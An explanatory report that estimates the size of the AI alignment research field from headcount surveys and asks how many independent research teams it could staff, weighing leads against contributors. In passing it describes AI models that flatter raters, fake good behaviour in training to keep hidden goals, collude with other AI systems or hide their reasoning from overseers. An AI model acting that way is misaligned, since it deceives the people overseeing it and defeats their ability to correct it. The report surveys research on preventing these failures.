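# How Many Alignment Researchers There Are, and How Many Independent Teams They Could Staff

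## What is being estimated, and why it matters

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Few people do this work, and fewer still could lead an attempt at its hardest part, aligning systems far more capable than people. This report estimates how many separate teams these researchers could form, each able to succeed even if the others' approaches turned out to be wrong.

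The number of independent teams matters because it changes what a sensible funder or research director would do. If the field can staff only one or two, choosing a direction means committing most of the field to it, and there is a strong case for spending the next grant on fixing whatever keeps the number down, perhaps a shortage of experienced leaders. With enough people for twenty teams, funders could reasonably back approaches they expect to fail.

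### Alignment, AI safety and superintelligence

Developers train a modern AI system instead of writing out the rules by which it answers questions. They repeatedly adjust its internal numbers until its outputs score well against examples or ratings, and the system can learn something other than what they wanted. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two such failures. Goal misspecification occurs when developers reward an imperfect stand-in for their real aim. For example, a system rewarded for answers that raters like may learn to flatter. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system learns a goal that fits its training data but applies it wrongly in new situations.

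The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. This works only while the raters can recognise good behaviour. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of raters who want to reward a very capable system's statement only if it is true, but cannot check whether it is.

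AI safety is a wider field than alignment. Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. A system that faithfully helps its user build a weapon is aligned with that user but still unsafe. Work against misuse can differ greatly from alignment research. *Alignment is not all you need*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a common view that better cybersecurity and existing measures against bioterrorism will handle most misuse, with some help from alignment. Safety also includes evaluations (tests of what a model can do), security and policy, so a headcount of safety staff overstates the number of people working on alignment.

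Superintelligent alignment is narrower than alignment. Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defines superintelligent AI as AI that is far better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where such superiority is possible. Much of today's alignment work is about the behaviour of current models, and researchers disagree about whether it also counts as work on superintelligent alignment. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*, do not count most of it. They work on AI safety but not on alignment, and they wrote the post after talking to someone who assumed that a large fraction of their colleagues were working directly on superintelligence.

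Several replies to the post rejected that line. One commenter called it a stretch to exclude incremental work, and expected that techniques for supervising models, inspecting their internals and understanding how they generalise would stay important as systems grow more powerful. Another pointed out that the phrase covers both methods that work at any level of capability and methods that work for the earliest superintelligent systems, which could then help to align their successors. The second kind may be much easier to develop.

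The forum writer plex puts the opposing case in *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026). In ordinary experiments, researchers assume that they can repeat a failed test and that nothing inside the experiment is faking the data. A system more capable than the researcher that knows it is under study may break both assumptions. When a reader asked why current methods would fail to carry over to stronger models, plex conceded that the post had not explained this for each method. Nobody has a superintelligent system to test this on, so a count of alignment researchers needs a narrow and a broad version. Published headcounts differ partly for this reason.

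### Why more than one attempt

An effort can count as an attempt if it aims at either of two targets. Carlsmith's is for someone to build superintelligent AI agents and become able to get their main benefits safely, without a loss of control in which AI systems end up as the dominant actors on the planet. He does not require the same method to work for every later system or to keep the world safe forever. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, sets a nearer target in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). People's task, he writes, is to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Such models would then work on aligning superintelligence.

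Neither one has an agreed method. Current models behave better than earlier ones on several measures, but *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, judges that the improvement has not kept pace with the rising stakes. In January 2026, Leike described the work as alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. His team had spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of hard tasks without clear right answers, but it made little progress and was not sure why.

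His colleague Evan Hubinger (2025) argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that while a person can read a record of a model's actions and tell whether something went wrong, researchers can correct the fault and test again. With a system smarter than its overseers, he argues, that check disappears. He lists nine lines of research that he thinks the hard part of the problem needs. These are parts of a programme, so nine groups working on one part each would not amount to nine attempts. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith denies that his own proposal is a solution, in the sense of a detailed and feasible plan that would work with high confidence, and doubts that it even deserves to be called a plan.

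Some researchers think this view is too pessimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that AI progress has been smooth, so researchers can fail many times and learn from each failure. If he is right, one well-run programme that corrects its own mistakes might be enough, and parallel attempts would mainly save time. His argument holds only while people can see the failures. Hubinger notes that the misaligned behaviour found so far has been easy to detect, often because the model spelled out its reasoning, and he expects more capable models to hide it better. The case for several attempts therefore depends on how likely failures are to become hard to see before anyone has a method that works.

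On another view, extra attempts would achieve nothing. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) states this view in its title and examines which alternatives are given up when particular technical approaches are pursued. Dung and Mai cite an earlier argument that perfect alignment is provably impossible. Even if that proof is sound, it does not rule out Carlsmith's target, which does not require an AI system to have perfect motives. It does weaken the case for any team whose plan depends on a complete guarantee.

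### People, years and teams

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to one full-time job. Five professors who each spend one day a week on alignment make one FTE. A person-year is one person working full time for a year, so ten people working for six months supply five person-years. One person working for five years supplies the same amount, but the two are poor substitutes for each other when each experiment has to wait for the result of the last.

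A research lead can choose a research direction, defend it and direct others in it. A research contributor does good research or engineering within a direction that a lead has set. Seniority is a poor guide to which of the two someone is, because a manager of twenty people may be carrying out someone else's plan and a recent graduate may have a plan worth staffing.

A credible attempt has its own account of how it could succeed, and enough people, time and model access to test that account. It need not be likely to succeed, and it achieves part of its purpose if it shows that its approach does not work. Requiring a "solution" in Carlsmith's strict sense would be too demanding, since his own proposal does not meet that standard.

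An independent team is one whose approach could succeed when the others fail, because it does not share their key assumptions. Dung and Mai supply a way to check for this. They took seven alignment techniques and asked which of seven general conditions could defeat each one. Five of the techniques show the pattern:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it, according to Dung and Mai |
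|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate the model's outputs | Extreme or sudden gains in capability; early deception; emergent misalignment; judging a task is no easier than doing it; bad generalisation from training |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI evaluator rates outputs against written principles | The same five, plus collusion between AI systems |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same six |
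| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | The same six without early deception; the cost is uncertain |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Early deception; bad generalisation from training |

Early deception here means that a model learns to behave well in training only so that it can keep different goals afterwards. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave across many others. The seventh condition is that developers refuse to accept a method's expense or loss of performance, which Dung and Mai call a safety tax. The first three techniques have a low safety tax and share nearly all their weaknesses, while debate and representation engineering share only one. These entries are Dung and Mai's theoretical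 judgements, which they call exploratory, and experiments could overturn any of them.

Three cases show how the definitions of a credible attempt and an independent team apply. In the first, one company has a group working on debate and another on representation engineering, each with its own lead, staff and access to models. These are two credible attempts, and their methods are independent apart from that shared weakness in generalisation. But the groups share an employer, so a single decision to cut safety research, or to ship a product before either group has finished, would stop both. The estimate should count two teams and record the company as a common point of failure.

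Two organisations that both rely on RLHF count as one independent team, even if they have separate staff and funds and each is making a credible attempt, because both fail if human raters cannot judge superhuman work. Replacing the human raters with AI evaluators in one of them would barely change this, since the two techniques share five conditions of failure. The second organisation is still useful, and can catch errors of execution that the first has missed. A reader replying to Leike observes that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another's work. But a second organisation offers little protection against a false assumption that both hold.

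A lone researcher with an original idea and no staff is the reverse case. The idea may be more independent than anything at a large company, and a commenter on Nguyen and Barnett's post argues that scattered individuals raise the odds of new approaches for this reason. But someone who cannot run the experiments needed to test the idea is not yet making a credible attempt, though one person might make some progress on a purely mathematical idea. This researcher counts in the estimate as a possible lead, and as a team once they have contributors and model access.

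### Solving alignment and building powerful AI

More teams can try to solve alignment without more companies building powerful AI, and adding teams has different effects from adding companies. If one alignment team finds a method that works, the others can copy it, so the best result matters most. When several companies build very capable systems, one company's loss of control could harm everybody, so the worst result may matter most.

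Competition adds to the danger. Bengio and colleagues define a race to the bottom as competition that drives actors to keep reducing safety precautions, quality standards or oversight to gain an advantage. Dung and Mai expect private AI companies to avoid the costlier safety methods for fear of falling behind, and Hubinger warns that a race could leave too little time to finish the research. Carlsmith notes that one developer could solve alignment by his definition and still be too late if a less careful developer had already let a dangerous system loose.

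Efforts to align AI and efforts to build it overlap. Alignment teams need capable models to study, and the companies that build those models also employ alignment researchers. A new company founded to build AI more safely adds both an alignment attempt and a competitor. Some alignment methods, such as RLHF, also add to the competition by making models more useful to customers as well as better behaved. The estimate counts alignment teams wherever they work, but an AI company with no credible alignment attempt of its own adds nothing to the total.

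### The steps of the estimate

1. Count the people who work on alignment, in FTEs, under both the narrow and the broad definition.
2. Sort them into leads and contributors, and find out which role is scarcer relative to what teams need.
3. Work out what one credible attempt takes: how many people in each role, for how many years, with what access to models.
4. Decide how many attempts are worth having. This depends on how far the teams' failures are correlated, and on what each additional team takes away from the others.
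5. Divide the people available in each role by the number that one attempt needs, and take the smallest answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 leads and 60 contributors were free to move, and that one attempt took 2 leads and 20 contributors. There would be leads enough for six teams and contributors enough for three, so the field could staff three, and more leads would not add a fourth. If those three teams had only two distinct approaches between them, the number of independent teams would be two.
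6. Choose a strategy by comparing the number of teams the field can staff with the number worth having. A shortfall could justify training more people in the scarce role, handing part of the work to AI systems, or concentrating on fewer attempts.

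## Counting the people who work on alignment

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so anyone who wants a number has to estimate it from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and personal knowledge of the field. The most detailed attempt, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), covers AI safety as a whole. McAleese listed the safety organisations he could find and estimated the full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each, which came to about 600 in technical research and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy.

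### A list of safety organisations

The technical list has 70 entries and 645 FTEs, of which 620 are at organisations still active in 2025. McAleese found the organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles a report. He then looked at their websites, team pages, LinkedIn and publications, and made what he called an intuitive guess of each one's FTEs. For the big AI companies, he worked partly from published research agendas and tried to include only teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

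A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, objected that this measures how many people work at AI safety organisations, not how many work on AI safety. McAleese agreed. Some employees of listed organisations do other work, but the reader expected the omissions to matter more. Many academics work on safety, some full time, without using the label or belonging to a safety organisation. He also thought the figure of 10 FTEs for his own group was far too low, and estimated 18. The technical list includes only one clearly Chinese group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, and the reader pointed out that a Beijing institute that openly calls itself an AI safety organisation had been omitted.

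Other errors inflate the total. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appears twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. Another reader wondered whether one row stood for volunteers, but McAleese said it was a mistake. Deleting either row leaves a total close to 600. A further 48 FTEs are at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, at Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley, and at the London Initiative for AI Safety. These organisations help produce alignment researchers, but their organisers would have to leave their jobs to join a research team, and any trainees in the total will soon be counted at another organisation.

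The largest deduction in counting alignment researchers is for people doing other kinds of safety work. McAleese puts 100 FTEs in evaluations, at the UK government's AI Security Institute and two smaller organisations, METR and Apollo Research. He puts another 21 in AI security and 5 in forecasting. Subtracting those 126 from 620 leaves 494, and also removing the duplicate row and the three training and hosting bodies leaves between 406 and 436. The range is rough because he gives each organisation a single category. Apollo tests models for deception, which many people would call alignment research. Some of the remaining people study jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules, and much of that work is meant to prevent misuse.

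The entries for the frontier labs are probably the least reliable. McAleese lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic (all under interpretability), 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He does not list xAI. One reader was surprised that the numbers were so small, and another believed that DeepMind's safety team had passed 40. McAleese replied that he might be underestimating these companies because they had grown so quickly, and that counting staff who work on safety only some of the time could raise the number of FTEs significantly.

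The non-technical list also has problems. It counts 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. McAleese said he could lower the figure. Hardly any of the people on this list could staff an alignment team, so the rest of the estimate leaves out the 500.

### How fast the field is growing

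McAleese fitted curves to his technical list and found that FTEs had grown by 21% a year and the number of organisations by 24%. He had no headcounts for earlier years, so he gave every organisation its 2025 size for each year since its founding. His model therefore gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started, and the total rises only when someone founds a new organisation. This makes the early years too large, so the field has probably grown faster than 21% a year. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that it had 30 people at most, against about 50 in the model, and McAleese accepted that his figure was too high.

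The field has grown since 2022. About 240 of the 620 FTEs are at organisations that started in 2023 or later, including 50 at the AI Security Institute.

McAleese had counted about 300 technical FTEs in 2022. His model at that time assumed that each organisation had grown steadily since its founding. It predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, 22% below the 620 he later counted. Much of the error came from the starting point, because the fitted curve put 2022 at about 200 instead of 300. Applying the model's 28% annual growth to 300 for three years would have given about 630.

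That match is partly luck, because the two counts cover different people. The 2022 total included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, among them independent researchers, academics and trainees. The 2025 list has only a few individuals, though McAleese said he might add a row for the rest. Between the two counts, he told the forum user Vaipan that he suspected academic safety research had grown faster than the new organisations. If he was right, the 2025 list leaves out people in the fastest-growing part of the field.

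One reader noticed that the 2022 version of McAleese's estimate put the number of technical researchers in 2016 at fewer than 50, while the 2025 version put it at more than 100. The reader reasoned that McAleese kept discovering people who had been working all along, and that the true current figure was therefore 50% to 100% higher than his estimate, or roughly 930 to 1,240 technical FTEs. McAleese replied that he had indeed added organisations, but had also changed his assumption about their past sizes, which alone would raise the 2016 figure considerably. The revisions are good evidence that the current total is too low, but they don't reliably show by how much.

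Older estimates vary too much to settle the growth rate. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that there were about ten technical groups with about ten researchers each, or about 100 people, up from about 30 in 2017. Two forum posts from the same year gave estimates of 150 and 100 to 200. 80,000 Hours estimated that 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI in any role, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 to 1,500. Comparing Todd's 100 with the 2025 count of 620 suggests that the field grew sixfold in three years, while McAleese's own two counts show it doubling.

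Safety researchers may be a shrinking share of the people who work on AI even if their number has doubled. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. One reader of McAleese's post took this and the growth in machine learning papers as signs that the workforce building AI was growing by 30% to 40% a year, but that is a guess from a few indicators.

### Safety staff at four companies

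The frontier labs do not publish how many safety researchers they employ, and they declined to tell Olson for her column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). She then asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to count them. The firm crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for staff doing safety-related work. According to the column, which Mint republished in full, it identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, 119 of them at Anthropic. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so safety staff were at most 3.4% of the workforce.

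Glass.ai used a wide definition, which should push its total above the number of alignment researchers. It included people with uninformative titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which are schemes that pay people to report flaws. It also counted security and the prevention of harm to users' mental health as safety-related work, alongside alignment. But a crawl cannot find researchers whose public profiles give no hint of safety work, and Olson accepts that the firm probably missed some relevant staff at each company.

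OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told her that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own figures. xAI did not reply. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety was embedded across all its key teams. Anthropic could be right about this and still have fewer than 119 alignment researchers, since security engineers and people who block misuse also reduce risks for a living, but nobody outside the company can check.

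Anthropic's remark about embedded work exposes a weakness in the method. A search of public profiles will count an engineer who spends one day a week on alignment either as one full researcher or not at all. If such part-time work is common, both the list and the crawl will miss much of it, and only the companies' own records could show how much there is.

Six months before Olson's column, McAleese had found 85 FTEs at three of the four companies, less than a quarter of Glass.ai's 373. Later hiring and the addition of xAI can explain only part of the gap. Most of it probably comes from the definitions, since McAleese looked for full-time technical safety teams and Glass.ai looked for anyone who might work on making AI safe to use. The number of full-time alignment researchers at these companies is probably between the two. Replacing the 85 with 373 would raise the reduced version of McAleese's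 list from about 420 FTEs to about 700.

### Who counts as an alignment researcher

The number of people in the field has long exceeded the number working on its hardest problem. In 2022 McAleese used "AI safety" and "AI alignment" interchangeably to mean work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. By 2023 people were citing his total of 300 as the number of alignment researchers in the world. At that time OpenAI had about 400 employees, about seven of them on its scalable alignment team, which worked on methods meant to keep working once models outperform the people supervising them. One company's decision can change numbers this small. Later that year OpenAI announced a larger Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team grew to about 20 people, and Mint recounts that it was gone within a year.

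*PSA*, which Nguyen and Barnett posted on June 12, 2026, gives the narrowest recent count. Its first version named two organisations: the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which pursues a research bet by its founder, Paul Christiano, and "probably" Sequent, which had announced itself the day before. It also mentioned some scattered people at universities or working independently. Nguyen and Barnett later added parts of Google DeepMind, for its work on debate and on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of how an idealised agent would reason and pursue goals). An entry of question marks stood for whatever they did not know about.

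In their original title, Nguyen and Barnett claimed that almost nobody was working on alignment. They came to think this was needlessly provocative and narrowed it to people "directly working on superintelligent alignment". They kept the list but said they had no strong view on exactly where to draw the line. They excluded capability evaluations, risk assessments, policy, demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and control (measures that stop a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned). They also excluded research on understanding misalignment, though they thought it perhaps deserved partial credit.

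They gave no headcount, but McAleese's list allows a rough one. The active organisations that he classes under agent foundations or theoretical safety research have 12 FTEs in total, including ARC's. That figure leaves out Sequent, the DeepMind researchers and the independents. It also leaves out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). McAleese marks MIRI's technical work as closed in 2024, but a commenter on *PSA* quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI as saying that it still has a very small alignment research team. The total is probably a few dozen people, but this is a guess, and the number of independents is the least certain part.

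In a reply on the same page, the commenter who called it a stretch to exclude incremental work puts the number doing direct alignment work at "a few hundred". Almost all of the difference is incremental research that Nguyen and Barnett leave out. The commenter also counts testing models for bad behaviour, and defends research that detects misalignment without directly fixing it. The commenter might recommend building "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the fault and test remedies, as the best way to work on alignment, and thinks better measurement and scientific understanding may be most of the problem.

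The reply takes the narrow group seriously. It acknowledges a real chance that incremental methods will break down during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve their successors, or that these methods will never work very well. It also calls ARC's work some of the most promising on the difficulties of scaling, and says that machine learning researchers and policymakers underrate foundational work. Nguyen and Barnett accept that some work on making current models behave well might help with the harder problem, and they take no position on whether the field has its priorities wrong. The two sides disagree mainly over which work counts as direct.

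Another commenter gave two likely reasons for defining alignment work so narrowly. The first is that what works on current systems may be weak evidence of what will work on superintelligent ones. The second is that researchers trying to align current systems will drift towards methods that depend on the model being weak, because those are the easiest to find. The commenter was unsure how much to believe either reason. The second is more troubling for a headcount, because it implies that several hundred people could work on alignment for years and add little to the part that matters most.

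One commenter also argued from history that engineers often succeed first and understand later, since steam engines came about a century before thermodynamics and canning about fifty years before germ theory. Another replied that theory gives people a chance of getting something right on the first attempt. A superintelligent system may require that, if a serious failure leaves nobody able to try again. Others cited general relativity, where theory came well before most of the evidence. None of these examples settles the question, but a person's view of it largely determines whether they count dozens of alignment researchers or hundreds.

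The list in *PSA* is hard to defend even on its own terms. Readers asked why it includes debate at DeepMind. One argued that debate is a way of producing training rewards and that nobody expects it to work at unlimited levels of capability, so if it qualifies, so does much of the work that *PSA* excludes. Another asked why ARC's ambitious and speculative interpretability work should count when work that builds on current interpretability does not. Readers also proposed adding CORAL, Geodesic, AE Studio, Softmax, and teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Staff of the first three proposed their own organisations, so their claims need some caution, but the list is clearly too short.

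One commenter suggested a more useful distinction for counting teams, between alignment agendas, which have a plan for how their work would solve the problem, and "meta-alignment" agendas, which produce tools or knowledge that should help whoever does have a plan. The commenter puts DeepMind's applied interpretability work in the second group, along with most of what Redwood Research, Truthful AI and Anthropic do. The first group is close to the definition of a credible attempt, which needs its own account of how it could succeed. By that standard, most of the field is not currently making an attempt, although some people at the companies would dispute the commenter's classification of their work.

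But someone who now builds tools could later join an attempt. A researcher who has trained model organisms at Redwood or Anthropic has skills that almost any empirical alignment team would want, whether or not the narrow count includes their current project. The narrow count is therefore better for estimating how much direct work is under way, and the broad count for estimating how many people could staff new attempts, though it does not show how many could lead one.

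Counting by research agenda would get closer to both. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* sorts the field by what researchers are trying to do and estimates the full-time staff. It warns that its categories overlap substantially, so adding up the agendas would count some people more than once. A list of organisations largely avoids double counting, but it treats everyone at Anthropic as if they worked on the same thing.

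### The counts compared

For the broad definition, a reasonable working range is 400 to 700 FTEs. The lower end is McAleese's list without evaluations, security, forecasting, the duplicate and the hosting bodies. The upper end replaces his figures for the frontier labs with Glass.ai's. The reply's "few hundred" is consistent with the lower half of the range, but it is one person's judgement, without a list to support it. The range leaves out most unlabelled academics and Chinese groups, and it rests mainly on data from September 2025. It starts from 620 technical FTEs, and a year's growth at 21% would add about 130 to that number. For the narrow definition, the best available guess is a few dozen people.

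| Definition | Figure | Date | Method | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety researchers, according to Todd | About 100 | 2022 | About ten groups of about ten people | Too low; other estimates that year reached 300 |
| Technical AI safety, first count by McAleese | About 300 FTEs | 2022 | List of organisations, plus about 80 other people | Too low; he later found more organisations |
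| Technical AI safety, second count by McAleese | About 620 FTEs | September 2025 | List of organisations, from websites, LinkedIn and publications | Too low for AI safety; uncertain for alignment |
| Non-technical AI safety, according to McAleese | About 500 FTEs | September 2025 | The same | Uncertain; some centres too high, some labs missing |
| Alignment, broadly defined | 406 to 436 FTEs | September 2025 | Subtraction from the list by McAleese | Too low, mainly for frontier labs and academia |
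| Safety staff at four frontier labs, reported by Olson | 373 people, 119 of them at Anthropic | March 2026 | Glass.ai's crawl of public sources | Too low for safety, according to three of the labs; probably too high for alignment |
| Direct alignment work, including incremental research | "A few hundred" people | June 2026 | Judgement in a reply to *PSA* | Unknown; no list behind it |
| Direct work on superintelligent alignment, according to *PSA* | Three named groups and some scattered people; perhaps a few dozen in all | June 2026 | The authors' own knowledge; the headcount is a rough inference | List too short; headcount uncertain |

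## Finding which kind of researcher is scarce

AI safety training programmes reject most of their applicants, yet organisations in the field struggle to find the people they need. Both can happen at once because most applicants are early in their careers and need supervision, and the field is short of supervisors. The number of teams the field could staff therefore depends less on total headcount than on how many people can lead research, manage it or start an organisation.

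### Many applicants and few places

Kairos and Constellation, which both run programmes for people entering AI safety, expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, roughly three to six times the 400 to 700 FTEs who work on alignment. They projected this number for 20 fellowships, based partly on data that stop in late 2024. It is not a forecast of new alignment researchers, because some of the fellowships are in AI policy and some people are probably counted twice. Kairos and Constellation say people usually go through several programmes to enter the field, and someone could take two in one year.

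Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the best known, accepts more. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort. Language models screened and scored the applications, cutting the pool to 804. Mentors then ranked 189 people, of whom 126 (5.7% of all applicants) received offers and 63 joined a waiting list. So MATS had no immediate place for a third of the people its mentors thought worth considering.

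Demand for research training is still rising. Kairos (2026) received 6,000 applications for the latest round of its SPAR training programme, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos thinks many of the extra applications are weaker, but that the number of strong ones has also grown.

Some of the people these programmes reject would probably have done well. MATS (2026) found that applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. Only admitted applicants could be rated, and they are more alike than the full pool, so these results probably understate how well the process separates strong applicants from weak ones. The results still make it hard to argue that every rejected applicant was unsuitable.

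### The shortage of supervisors

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The technical organisations described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before mentoring quality falls, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who can work almost unsupervised from the start.

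They also rely heavily on references from people they know, because a bad hire uses up supervision they cannot spare. Teichman found that a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had worked with the candidate counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. This helps explain why so many people want fellowships, which give a newcomer several months of work alongside someone whose opinion employers trust.

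Job advertisements fit this account. According to *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), eight AI safety organisations had 69 open roles on June 17, 2026. About four were open to people early in their careers, and about 32 had senior titles. The sample is small and leaves out jobs that organisations fill through their networks without advertising. Many of the senior roles, such as chief of staff and director, are also not research jobs.

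Hiring is limited by more than supervision. Teichman found that some larger organisations clearly had room to grow but could not get internal approval for more posts. At the frontier labs, much safety work consists of building tested ideas into products without making the model worse at something else. Nobody can learn that work outside a frontier lab, so the labs fill many of these jobs with their own engineers, and even a good outside researcher may be the wrong candidate.

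Teichman's findings are impressions from interviews, and MATS chose which organisations to approach. MATS also has an interest in the result, because it trains people for these organisations.

### Leads, contributors and managers

A shortage of senior people could be a shortage in any of several roles. MATS sorts technical staff into three types. Connectors create new research agendas, Iterators run experiments on existing agendas, and Amplifiers manage projects and support other people's research. Connectors roughly correspond to the estimate's research leads, and Iterators to its research contributors.

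Employers mostly want Iterators. In MATS's 2024 report on 31 interviews, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted Iterators with some experience, while those with ten to thirty also wanted Amplifiers. Teichman still found a strong preference for Iterators in 2025. This appears to be evidence against a shortage of leads.

But an organisation hires people to advance its own agenda, which usually came from its founder. Teichman told a reader that most organisations start with one Connector and everyone else iterates. They have little reason to recruit someone with a rival plan, however badly the field needs one. Vacancies are therefore good evidence of what existing teams lack, but not of what a new team would need. Teichman thinks that producing people who set agendas may be worth more to the field than adding people to current programmes.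 Most of the technical organisations he interviewed expected to want more Connectors within two years, as AI systems take over routine experimental work. MATS has not formally checked how its 2024 findings held up, so these forecasts have no track record yet.

There is a separate shortage of research managers, who keep projects and people on course but need not choose the direction. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which followed a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, describes research management as "a substantial bottleneck". The job requires management experience and some knowledge of the research, and most people who care about AI safety would rather do research themselves. 80,000 Hours adds that a great research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher. In its advertisement *Research Manager* (2026), MATS asks for two to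 five years' experience, which can be in research, project management, people management or mentoring.

Kairos and Constellation think the tightest shortage is of generalists, meaning founders, programme managers, operations staff and others who make projects happen. Drawing on their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior leaders, they report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy outside research may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five meet the core requirements. They made this argument while announcing a training programme for generalists, and also said the supply of strong researchers was "far from solved".

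Some of the generalist shortage may come from how organisations choose candidates. A reader who does this kind of work at a think tank argued that a really good manager can learn the basics of a new field in two or three weeks. One of the post's authors replied that managers in small organisations make strategic decisions every week, and that newcomers can need months to learn enough to make them well. Another reader, who had spent more than 12 years building organisations, kept being rejected at the CV stage for lack of an AI safety background. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made.

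If the think-tank reader is right, organisations could ease the shortage of managers within months by changing whom they interview. The shortage of leads would be much harder to ease. Teichman describes research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and scope projects without constant guidance, as perhaps the hardest skill to teach. His interviewees also said that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Leads are therefore probably the scarcer role when counting separate teams, while a lack of managers mainly limits how large each team can grow.

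### Kidd's case for more leads

Kidd (2023) had already argued in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* that a shortage of leads was the main obstacle to running more alignment efforts at once.

The first is that more alignment research should run in parallel. If powerful AI arrives soon, the existing teams may not have time to try one approach after another. Separate teams can also pursue agendas that fail for different reasons, and a field with no agreed way of studying its problem needs more plans, especially for the worst case. Kidd adds that new funders want knowledgeable people to run projects and may back worse ones if nobody suitable is available. Kidd also argues that alignment organisations should stay small, because they lose focus when they outgrow their research managers.

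The second step is about what limits the number of efforts. Kidd writes, "Research contributors are a serial bottleneck; leads are a parallel bottleneck." Suppose a team has one lead and four contributors. Adding four more contributors may let it finish its experiments sooner, but it will still test only one idea. The field needs a second lead to test a second idea at the same time.

Kidd thinks a lead is hard to replace because alignment researchers get little clear feedback on whether their work is useful. Someone has to have a view of what could go wrong and how the research would prevent it, and revise that view as AI changes. Much of the research that is ready to start could also speed up AI development, so someone has to judge whether it is worth doing. Contributors are easier to find. Bootcamps such as ARENA can train many of them because the teaching needs few alignment researchers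 and relies on machine learning tutors, who are plentiful.

Kidd's evidence includes the case of Redwood Research, an AI safety group that shrank partly because it could not hire or train more research managers. He also cites MIRI, which immediately hired five more people when one researcher joined, despite a long hiring freeze. The MIRI case supports his claim about leads fairly well, but the Redwood case is about managers. Kidd treats the two roles as one, and 80,000 Hours gives good reason to distinguish them.

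The third step is that mentorship and a group of peers are the best way to produce leads. A mentor gives quick feedback, helps newcomers avoid predictable mistakes and passes on unwritten knowledge. Peers can take turns proposing plans and attacking them, or a theorist can work with someone who runs experiments. Trainees may absorb their mentor's assumptions and go on to lead teams that fail in the same way. Kidd answers that they should learn the mentor's view thoroughly without deferring to it, and notes that MATS scholars have published useful criticisms of their mentors' agendas.

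Later evidence supports two of his claims. The size of the fellowships suggests that contributors are comparatively easy to train, and Teichman's interviews suggest that a lack of senior people holds organisations back. His remark that few alignment organisations had been founded is out of date, since well over a third of the technical staff McAleese counted in 2025 worked at organisations started in 2023 or later.

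The claim that mentorship produces leads is the hardest to check. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and about 10% founded AI safety organisations. But MATS selects promising people, some of whom would have done this anyway, and its more successful alumni are more likely to answer its survey. A founder may also be continuing someone else's line of research, so the 10% figure doesn't measure how many alumni became new leads.

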